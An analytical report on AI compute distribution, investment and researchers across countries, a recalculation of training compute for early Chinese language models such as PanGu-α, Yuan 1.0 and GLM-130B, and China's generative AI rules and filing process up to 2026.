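Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the census, lists AI data centres in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries.) American companies ran 87 of the AI hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

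Hawkins and colleagues then asked who controls this hardware. Thirty-three countries have AI chips on their territory, but only the United States, China and a few European countries have chips run by a domestic cloud company, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, only the United States and China also have a domestic supplier for the chips. Voronoi puts the American share of the world's AI chips at over 95%.

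The census counts a region with a hundred A100s the same as one with twenty thousand, because providers don't publish how many chips they have. It also covers only public clouds, so it misses France's Jean Zay supercomputer, which trained BLOOM, and Colossus, owned by the American company xAI, which was the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025. So 24 is the number of countries where a developer could rent a suitable chip, and the number where it could rent enough of them for a frontier model is certainly much smaller.

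A smaller pilot gives some idea of the position in 2023. It found that six providers had 187 cloud regions of all kinds in 39 economies. Only 13 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had chips suited to training, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. The later census covered three more providers and also included countries outside the OECD, so the difference between 13 and 24 doesn't measure growth.

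### Money

American AI companies raised $47.4 billion in private investment in 2022, as Stanford HAI reported, and six times as much in 2025. These totals cover deals such as venture capital rounds but not what Google spent on its own models from its profits, so they understate the resources behind American AI.

Private investment totals also understate China's AI funding because they leave out government "guidance funds", which are supposed to earn a return while serving the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. From 2013 to 2025, American companies raised $757 billion in private investment and Chinese companies raised $132 billion, but more than half of the American money arrived in 2024 and 2025. Through 2023, the totals were about $362 billion and $110 billion. Adding the guidance funds would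 bring China's total to about $294 billion, roughly four-fifths of the American figure.

That comparison is rough, because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both Chinese figures. But it suggests that China wasn't short of money for AI in general in the early 2020s. Investors in the United States were more willing to put very large sums into a few companies that trained general-purpose models. The difference has since grown much larger. In 2025, companies working on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) raised $163.6 billion in the United States and $4.7 billion in China and Europe combined.

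### Researchers

In 2022, 54% of the researchers credited on major language and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) worked at American institutions, 22% at British ones and 8% at Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. Britain's share was large for the country's size, mainly because of Google-owned DeepMind.

The latest figures use a broader definition and leave out China. They show 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, over four times as many as in India, the next highest. China also has many researchers, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

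These counts go by where people work, so they don't show how many came from abroad. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and runs it, was born in Taiwan. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3 and GPT-4, was born in the Soviet Union and grew up in Israel and Canada. Migration figures also suggest that the country relied on newcomers. Stanford HAI finds that more AI researchers have moved to the United States than left it in every year since 2020, though the surplus peaked in 2022 and had fallen by about 92% by 2025. The number arriving dropped by 80% in the last year.

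The researchers already there haven't left, so the effect on American laboratories may take years to appear. I don't expect it to matter much for the models of 2026, but it could matter a good deal for those of the 2030s, especially if researchers who would once have gone to California stay in Beijing or London.

### The bet on scale

In 2020, the best-equipped organisation for training GPT-3 may have been the US government. Its Summit supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s, the type of chip OpenAI used. At 40% of their peak speed:

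(3.15 × 10^23) ÷ (3.46 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 228,000 seconds

That is less than three days. Oak Ridge's next machine, Frontier, was the leading system in Pilz and colleagues' data in June 2022. By the same calculation, it could have trained GPT-4 in about 40 days. The real times would have been longer, because scientists shared both machines and because the training software for Frontier's AMD chips was less mature than Nvidia's. Still, the government owned hardware of the right size and used it for science. Pilz and colleagues say these machines were designed for many kinds of research. Nobody in charge of them had a commercial reason to spend weeks training a chatbot on one.

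OpenAI did have such a reason, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, a year before GPT-3 came out. Google also had the means, but Cottier found that it was not yet convinced of the payoff. Spending rose quickly after GPT-3. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing for a training run cost $1.8 million for GPT-3, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. (Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was $12 million, so the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may have been nearer sevenfold than fortyfold.) The hardware in Colossus alone cost about $7 billion.

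I think this willingness to bet explains more of the lead between 2020 and 2023 than the number of chips in the country does. A suitable machine was not enough at Oak Ridge, and Google hesitated even though it had both a machine and a first-rate team. The cloud companies mattered because they could afford to lose the money they bet.

The US lead belonged to companies. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment over the same years was about $471 billion, 23 times as much. The government could stop a company from selling chips abroad, but it had no frontier model and hadn't decided which models the companies should build.

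### A supply chain that runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands

The American companies that design AI chips have them made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures virtually every leading AI chip. A chip consists of many layers of tiny circuits. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a disc of silicon, and other machines etch the pattern and add material.

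Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the H100 and later chips. TSMC made the A100 with an older type of lithography machine, and ASML is the leading supplier of those too. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. This memory is made by the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Specialist companies package and test the finished chip.

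Companies throughout the chip supply chain use American technology, including software for designing chips, many of the machines in TSMC's factories, and parts of ASML's products. This gives the US government leverage abroad through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology to a given country or buyer. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with US technology, so the US government can forbid a Taiwanese factory to make a chip for a Chinese customer. The US government used the rule against both Russia and China in 2022.

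The United States has the most leverage when its allies cooperate. ASML needs licences from the Dutch government to export its most advanced machines, and keeping those machines out of China would be much harder if the Dutch refused to help. Taiwan and South Korea have their own interests, since China is a large customer for both.

The United States depends on the same supply chain, so a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake in Taiwan would cut off American companies along with everybody else. Existing chips would keep working, but a long interruption would stop the rapid growth on which the companies have based their plans. By Stanford HAI's figures, about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 had been added that year. TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025, which reduces the risk somewhat, but most of the supply still comes from Taiwan.

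### Electricity

Electricity was not a serious obstacle in the early 2020s, when the chips for a GPT-4 run needed only about 10 megawatts. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 American households use. Stanford HAI estimates that the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres rose from 3.6 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 29.6 gigawatts two years later, close to the peak demand of New York state.

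The power needs of the leading AI supercomputer have doubled roughly every year. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if this continues, the largest one in 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They think the chips and the money are feasible but expect power to become the main constraint, and they doubt that the United States can easily add generating capacity fast enough.

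Companies can partly get around this by spreading one training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did with its first Gemini models. They can also build in countries where power is easier to obtain. That would give countries like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which already invest in AI data centres, something to bargain with. But most of these foreign projects are still small compared with the leading American ones, and the US government could withhold the chips if one of them threatened its lead.

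## How close was China between 2020 and 2022?

Chinese developers could build a model like GPT-3 by the end of 2021, but a year later they were still well short of the frontier. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, published what seems to be the country's first GPT-3-class model in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. Tsinghua University in Beijing matched GPT-3's training compute in July 2022. By then Google had announced PaLM, which used eight times as much. Some Western observers thought China was closer, or even ahead, partly because Chinese developers kept announcing models with more parameters than GPT-3.

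### A study of 26 models

Two American political scientists, Ding and Xiao (2023), made the first detailed survey of these models in English, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. They examined 26 language and multimodal models released between 2020 and 2022, aiming to pick the most significant by parameter count and training compute. For each model, they recorded its developer, funder, chips, data, test scores and access rules, and whether the developers discussed ethics, as they did for 12 of the 26. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and followed the debate on Chinese social media.

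The sample is more mixed than that rule suggests. It includes ConSERT, a small language model that took a few minutes to train on one chip, and an image model that the University of Waterloo in Canada developed with Alibaba. Another model came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and Peking University. Only a few of the 26 are useful evidence of who could have built a frontier language model.

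Only three of the 26 developers said they had trained without Nvidia chips. Ding and Xiao's three examples are PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and BaGuaLu, but Baidu trained Titan partly on Nvidia's V100s. The total is still three, because their table also includes Zidong Taichu, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained on Huawei's chips. The table lists Nvidia chips for 16 models and no manufacturer for the other seven, so three is a minimum, although Alibaba had planned to use Nvidia's A100s for at least one of those seven.

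Chinese text was not scarce. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released a collection with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. After filtering 866 terabytes of web pages and adding text from other sources, Inspur had 5 terabytes of good text, enough to train its largest model without repeating a document.

Chips were a bigger problem. Alibaba planned to train a model called PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao concluded that a lack of computing power had held back some Chinese models, while others had matched or passed GPT-3's training compute. But several of their compute figures are wrong, including those for the most important models.

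### Four models, recalculated

The table below gives the training compute of four of the largest Chinese language models, estimated with the usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens. The same formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3.

| Model | Main developers | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Recalculated compute (FLOP) | Ding and Xiao's table (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
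| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | Apr 2021 | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 16% |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Oct 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 84% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | Dec 2021 | 260 billion | still training | unknown | 4.2 × 10^22 | unknown |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI | Aug 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 99% |

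PanGu-α was the first Chinese model with more parameters than GPT-3. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (*PanGu-α*, 2021) began training it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, then cut the number to 1,024 partway through because they wanted the rest for other experiments. They acknowledge that the model was under-trained, since its predictions were still improving when they stopped. They ran their main benchmark tests only on much smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for the full-size model is mostly samples of its writing and a measure of how well it predicted text.

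The figure of 40 billion tokens is uncertain. Ding and Xiao give it, and Inspur's engineers must have used a similar one when they compared PanGu-α with their own model. But Huawei's breakdown of its training text adds up to about 260 billion tokens, which would put PanGu-α's compute slightly above GPT-3's. The breakdown probably describes the training run Huawei had planned. The full-size model predicted its training text only slightly better than the 13-billion-parameter version did, and training on 260 billion tokens should have produced a larger improvement.

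Inspur came much closer to GPT-3. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, put their training compute at 4,095 petaflop-days and GPT-3's at 3,640, and Ding and Xiao repeat the comparison. The two figures count different things. Inspur's chips repeated some calculations to save memory, so its engineers multiplied by eight where the usual formula multiplies by six. Counted in the same way as GPT-3, Yuan 1.0 used about 16% less compute. (The figure in Ding and Xiao's table looks like a slip with units, because 4,095 petaflop-days is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.)

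The engineering was still good. Inspur kept 2,128 chips running at 45% of their peak speed, close to the 47% that Meta later reached on OPT-175B. In Inspur's test, people trying to tell the model's news stories, poems and dialogues from human ones were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, though the test used only 24 pieces of writing and 83 questionnaires.

Ding and Xiao give two training compute figures for ERNIE 3.0 Titan that differ by a factor of seven. Their table lists 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, while their text gives 28 days on 2,048 V100s, or 3,634 petaflop-days, which is about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger figure comes from *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), where it is an estimate for training a model like GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, not for Titan. Titan was still training when Baidu published the paper, so no final total was possible. It would have needed about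 64 billion tokens to reach the GPT-3 class and about 200 billion to match GPT-3. Baidu may have trained it that far in 2022 without announcing it.

Ding and Xiao's figure for GLM-130B is far too low, apparently because they counted servers as chips. They list "96 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 2 months", but Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, used 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips. Ninety-six A100s running for 60 days at 30% of their peak speed would give 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the table. The real total was nearly seven times higher. Ding and Xiao were therefore right that a Chinese developer had roughly matched GPT-3's compute by the end of 2022, but the clearest example is GLM-130B, which they thought had used a seventh of GPT-3's compute.

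### How good was GLM-130B?

GLM-130B is the best evidence of what Chinese researchers could do by 2022, because its developers tested it in English and published the weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 44.8%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters, on all 12 Chinese tasks in the comparison.

GLM-130B did less well against PaLM. On 24 varied tasks, it scored 13.3 and PaLM 8.1 when the models saw no examples. With one example, PaLM rose to 37.8 and GLM-130B reached only 14.9. Zeng and colleagues think GLM-130B did well without examples partly because its training data included some instruction-following exercises. The scores with one example are probably a better guide to the difference between the two models, since learning from examples in the prompt was what had made GPT-3 notable.

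More computing time would probably have helped. The Tsinghua team had the cluster for 60 days, and GLM-130B's exam score was still rising when training had to end. The team had also spent months and more than 30 failed trials finding out why very large training runs kept collapsing. Other developers were having similar trouble. Meta released OPT-175B two months before GLM-130B finished training, and BigScience released BLOOM the month it finished, so Tsinghua was about level with the main open efforts to reproduce GPT-3. GLM-130B scored almost 13 percentage points higher than BLOOM on MMLU.

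### Wu Dao 2.0 and the trillion-parameter models

Wu Dao 2.0, which BAAI announced in the summer of 2021, alarmed people abroad more than any other Chinese model of the period. It reportedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained.

Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of models. It included a language model in two sizes (11 billion and 198 billion parameters), a model for images and text, an image generator called CogView, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. Press reports attributed the abilities of the whole family to a single system. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders couldn't check what it could do. BAAI may also have worded its test questions differently from OpenAI, which makes some of its comparisons with GPT-3 unreliable.

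The parameter count was also misleading because the largest Chinese models were mixtures of experts, whereas GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, parts of the model are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind that Huawei built with 1.085 trillion parameters. The model first assigns each token to a group of experts according to the type of text, such as Chinese, English or computer code, and then sends it to one expert in that group. The formula for training compute should therefore include only the parameters that each token uses.

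Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, and the company trained it on 512 V100s in ten days. Even at peak speed, those chips would have performed only 5.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

Mixtures of experts were a reasonable choice for developers with few chips, since they add parameters with much less extra arithmetic. They don't save memory, though, because all the experts still have to be stored. Huawei's engineers estimated that training PanGu-Σ in the normal way would take more than 1,000 chips. They had 512, so they moved part of the data into the memory of ordinary processors. Ren and colleagues write that the number of AI chips available is often the main barrier to training models this large, and that few trillion-parameter models had come with thorough test results. In late 2021, Sun and colleagues knew of no mixture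 of experts that had outperformed the best dense models, though they had just built a very large dense model and so had some reason to prefer that design.

### The state laboratories

The Chinese government was more directly involved in building these models than the American government was. It had traditionally paid for research through grants from a national science foundation. By 2020 it also had laboratories that brought together universities, companies and public money and could fund or train a large model themselves. Ding and Xiao describe three of them, and 11 of the 26 models they cover had at least one of these three laboratories among their developers.

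BAAI was the most ambitious. Its stated aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing authorities sponsored it as a non-profit in 2018. It recruited academics from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and worked with senior people from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. By Ding and Xiao's count, it helped build nine of the 26 models, including GLM-130B, although the GLM-130B paper lists only Tsinghua and Zhipu AI as its authors' institutions.

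In April 2022, readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in a 200-page review by nearly 100 BAAI collaborators. Ding and Xiao suggest that BAAI may have struggled to coordinate so many people. The review involved much looser teamwork than a training run does, so the episode is weak evidence about BAAI's ability to build models.

Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, founded in 2018, mattered mainly for its computing power. It was one of Huawei's partners on PanGu-α, and Baidu trained Titan partly on the lab's Huawei chips. Baidu got as many as 1,920 of them working together, but only after reorganising the model to suit the hardware. Huawei's chips were slow at some of the small, irregular calculations that Nvidia's handled easily. The lab gave Huawei a place to show that its chips could train a very large model when most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's.

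The government of Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017. The lab worked with BAAI and others on BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model that ran on a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors. Ding and Xiao write that BaGuaLu had 174 trillion parameters, but according to their table, the team trained a version with 14.5 trillion and showed that the system could handle 174 trillion. The table gives no test scores for either. BaGuaLu seems to have been more a demonstration of the supercomputer than a useful language model.

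Unlike the US government, these laboratories had a mandate to build general-purpose models. But they spread their effort over many projects, and none is known to have carried out a training run much larger than GPT-3's. They were partly motivated by fear of dependence. OpenAI didn't offer GPT-3 in China, and one BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade".

### Close behind, or overestimated?

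Ding and Xiao thought the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art. One of their two kinds of evidence was parameter count, which they treated as a rough proxy for performance, while noting that Chinchilla had shown the importance of training data. Yuan 1.0 was trained on 0.7 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 on 1.7 and Chinchilla on about 20, so a Chinese model with more parameters than GPT-3 could easily have been worse.

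The other was test results. An English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, a smaller predecessor of Titan, set a record on a well-known test of language understanding, and CogView generated images from captions better than OpenAI's first DALL-E, according to its developers. These results show that Chinese researchers were competitive in several parts of AI, but neither came from testing a model of GPT-3's size on the varied tasks that had made GPT-3 stand out.

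Two months after the study came out, Ding said in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, that people in the West persistently overestimated China's abilities. His example was Wu Dao 2.0, a model that had attracted a lot of attention but that nobody talked about any more. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. The two positions are compatible, because a two-year lag is short by the standards of most advanced technology, but American companies had moved on to much larger models in that time.

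GLM-130B fits the upper end of Ding's range, since its training ended 26 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The gap to the newer American models was larger:

| American model | Training compute relative to GLM-130B | Had a Chinese developer matched its compute by the end of 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | about the same | Yes, after about 26 months |
| PaLM (April 2022) | 8 times | No known case after 20 months |
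| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 64 times | No known case after 9 months |

Alibaba trained Qwen-72B, released in November 2023, with about half of PaLM's compute and a fifteenth of GPT-4's. A Chinese company could have trained something larger in secret, but the clusters used to train these four models make that unlikely for 2022. Even if all of Inspur's 2,128 chips were A100s, they would have needed more than 14 months to train a model at the GPT-4-class threshold.

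Ding attributes the gap more to incentives than to a lack of chips. Laboratories at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to spend heavily on an unproven idea. Chinese managers could justify building a model like GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. A lack of chips is at most part of the explanation, because Chinese companies could buy A100s until US export controls stopped them in late 2022.

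Ding also noticed that none of the 26 models used anything like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for making a model more helpful, though he acknowledged that he might have overlooked a Chinese example. In this method, people rate the model's replies, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Ding argued that the technique had contributed more to ChatGPT than size had, and that the published papers probably left out much of the knowledge needed to make it work. This weakness was surely easier to fix than a 64-fold difference in compute, because it required skilled people and modest sums rather than tens of thousands of chips.

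He was more pessimistic about how quickly China would put AI to use. About 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with about 100 in China. He used these counts as a rough measure of how many engineers each country could train to adapt existing models. He also expected China's controls on political speech to push its companies away from public chatbots and towards business software.

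## What did the Chinese government require of its own AI developers?

The Chinese government let its developers train models of any size. From August 2023, however, companies had to assess a chatbot's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates public AI services, before offering it to the general public. The controls on political speech that Ding expected to discourage public chatbots were much older than this requirement, but most of the rules written for public chatbots came after the 26 models he and Xiao had surveyed.

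### The campaign against the technology companies

Between 2020 and 2022 the government acted against the country's largest technology companies. Regulators suspended the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies also took board seats at some companies. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the Communist Party felt secure enough to do this. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and many officials thought China had caught up in AI generally because Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition.

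None of these three cases was about training AI models. The campaign matters here mainly because the CAC came out of it as the dominant technology regulator. The agency had begun by managing online content, and its first rules on algorithms still mostly dealt with what people saw online.

### Two rules that came before ChatGPT

The CAC and three other agencies issued the first of these rules, on recommendation algorithms, at the end of 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces it to a 2017 party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, where software rather than editors chose what each person read. The rule's definition of a recommendation algorithm includes "generative or synthetic" ones, according to the English translation from DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation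 Management Provisions*, 2022). The rule would probably have covered a company that opened a chatbot to the Chinese public in spring 2022, although nobody had written it with chatbots in mind.

The rule created a registry that later rules have reused. A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rule doesn't define these phrases, which could easily describe any popular app. The company has ten working days from launch to report the type of algorithm, what the service does and the results of its own safety assessment. If the paperwork is complete, the regulator must issue a filing number within 30 working days. On paper, then, companies only have to notify the regulator, and only after launch. Fines are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), but regulators can also suspend updates to a service.

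The second rule dealt with "deep synthesis", a term that Tencent had popularised as a politer name for deepfakes. The CAC finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. The technologies it covers include question-and-answer dialogue (AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), from an online collection of AI laws). Providers must check their users' real identities, review what users type and what the system produces, and label content that could mislead people. Companies that supply the underlying technology must also file. App stores must check that a service has completed its filing and safety assessment, so the rule has some force even without inspections.

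### What changed between April and July 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft regulation on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version, the Interim Measures, came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The table compares DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

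| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; an explicit exemption for research, development and use that stay out of public reach |
| Political values | Output must "reflect the Socialist Core Values" | Providers and users must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" |
| Banned content | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false information, and anything that may upset economic or social order | A similar list, with harm to the nation's image added and the words on economic and social order gone |
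| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take "effective measures" to make it more so |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Safety assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people; no timing given |
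| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Users' real names | Compulsory | No clause, though the deep synthesis rule still applies |
| Fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan | No amount of its own; penalties come from other laws, with suspension of the service for serious cases |

The draft's clause on training data was the only one that developers could not have met. Training text includes novels, jokes, advertisements and people contradicting each other, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. The Carnegie Endowment calls the draft's standard effectively impossible. The final text requires effort rather than a guarantee, so a company can comply by showing what it did to clean its data.

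The political requirement hardly changed. Companies had lobbied on what was technically feasible, and the final text shows little sign that anyone won a concession on ideology. A provider is still responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content, which is a much heavier burden than hosting what other people write.

The exemption for research, apparently the largest concession, may have been partly a clarification. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applies to all research and development of generative AI, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only people who develop or use such products to serve the public. Developers could not be sure which reading the CAC would choose. The final text removed that doubt, so a company or university could train a model, test it and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures.

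Selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service, so a developer can't avoid the rules by leaving the chatbot to another company. The data requirements also apply to a provider's original training run, so a laboratory that trains a model privately and later decides to offer it to the public may find that its training data doesn't meet them. The Measures don't mention open weights, so it is unclear whether publishing them counts as providing a service to the public.

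The government had several reasons to soften the draft. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, the economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022 by the Carnegie Endowment's figures, and the US export controls of October 2022 looked as if they might cripple Chinese AI. Chinese scholars held round tables and published proposed amendments, while Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final text. The second signatory was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which had more reason than the CAC to care about growth. The Measures commit the state to building shared computing infrastructure and public collections of training data.

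### From a finished model to a public service

The Measures require a safety assessment but don't describe one. The details are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the document on 29 February 2024 after circulating a draft the previous October. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI were among the organisations that drafted it, so companies subject to the assessment helped write its requirements.

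The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that covers pornography and false information as well as subversion. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven are violations of individual rights, and two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company must show that its data and its model's answers are mostly free of these risks.

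| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of all the data | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% clean |
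| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company has to start work on the first three checks long before its model is finished. It may not collect data from a website that fails the 5% test or train on a collected source that fails, and it must filter whatever it keeps. The software check covers a tenth of the data, which for a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen-72B was, is about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Scanning text for keywords takes much less computing power than training on it, though, so the burden is mostly engineering work.

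The company needs a keyword list for the scan. The list should contain at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the company should update it every week. The company also needs classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise prohibited content that contains no obvious keyword.

After training the model, the company tests it with its bank of questions. People, keyword software and classifiers each judge a sample of the answers, and at least 90% must pass by each method. This standard is less lenient than it sounds because the questions are about the listed risks, and a model that fails one in ten of them would presumably fail far less often in ordinary conversation.

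The last two checks test for opposite failures, refusing too little and refusing too much. With 300 questions in each sample, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 15 of those it is supposed to answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that mentions China, so it has to teach the model which political answers are acceptable, which takes more skill than blocking words.

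The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, normally sign an in-house report. The company may report that it falls short on some points if it explains why and what it plans to do. It then submits the report with its filing through the local office of the cyberspace regulator. After launch, it must employ people to monitor the service. It must also act against users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending them.

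Chinese law calls the procedure a filing rather than a licence, and the Measures refer back to the 2022 registry rule, which allowed companies to file after launch. In practice, though, it works much more like permission. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down public services that haven't completed their filing, particularly large ones. The technical document is not a law, but it sets out what companies should put in the report they need for their filing. The Carnegie Endowment describes these standards as highly burdensome but clearer than what came before.

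A national standard based on the document took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers, and moves the keyword lists and question banks into an appendix of reference methods. It adds checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a phone or laptop. Three earlier demands are missing from its main requirements:

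- Companies had been barred from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Taken literally, that would have excluded Wikipedia, which was part of GPT-3's training data.
- A company building on somebody else's foundation model had to choose one that was already on file, which shut out GPT-4 and most other foreign models.
- Companies had to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure.

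The new standard is officially only a recommendation, and the American researchers who published the English translation doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and frequently replace their models.

### How many services have completed the filing?

The CAC had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023, four months after the Measures took effect. Cui (2025), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reports the CAC's totals up to July 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the year-end figures. The February 2026 totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The April totals are the February totals plus the 72 services and 49 applications in Digital Policy Alert's next notice (2026).

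| By the end of | Services on file | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| July 2025 | more than 490 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The last column counts products that simply call a model already on file. These products go through a simpler registration with the local regulator, so a company that builds a tutoring app on Alibaba's model doesn't have to repeat Alibaba's tests.

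These totals are a poor guide to how many Chinese companies can train a large model from scratch, because a service on file may not be a new foundation model. They also exclude failed and withdrawn applications, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from them. Chinese developers had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, according to an industry report described by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). That is about twice the number of services on file. Some of the models not on file are presumably for research or internal use, which the Measures exempt.

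### Labels and artificial companions

The government has added to these rules since 2023 instead of replacing them. Scholars and officials had discussed a single national AI law, but the government postponed the law when it shifted its focus to helping companies catch up.

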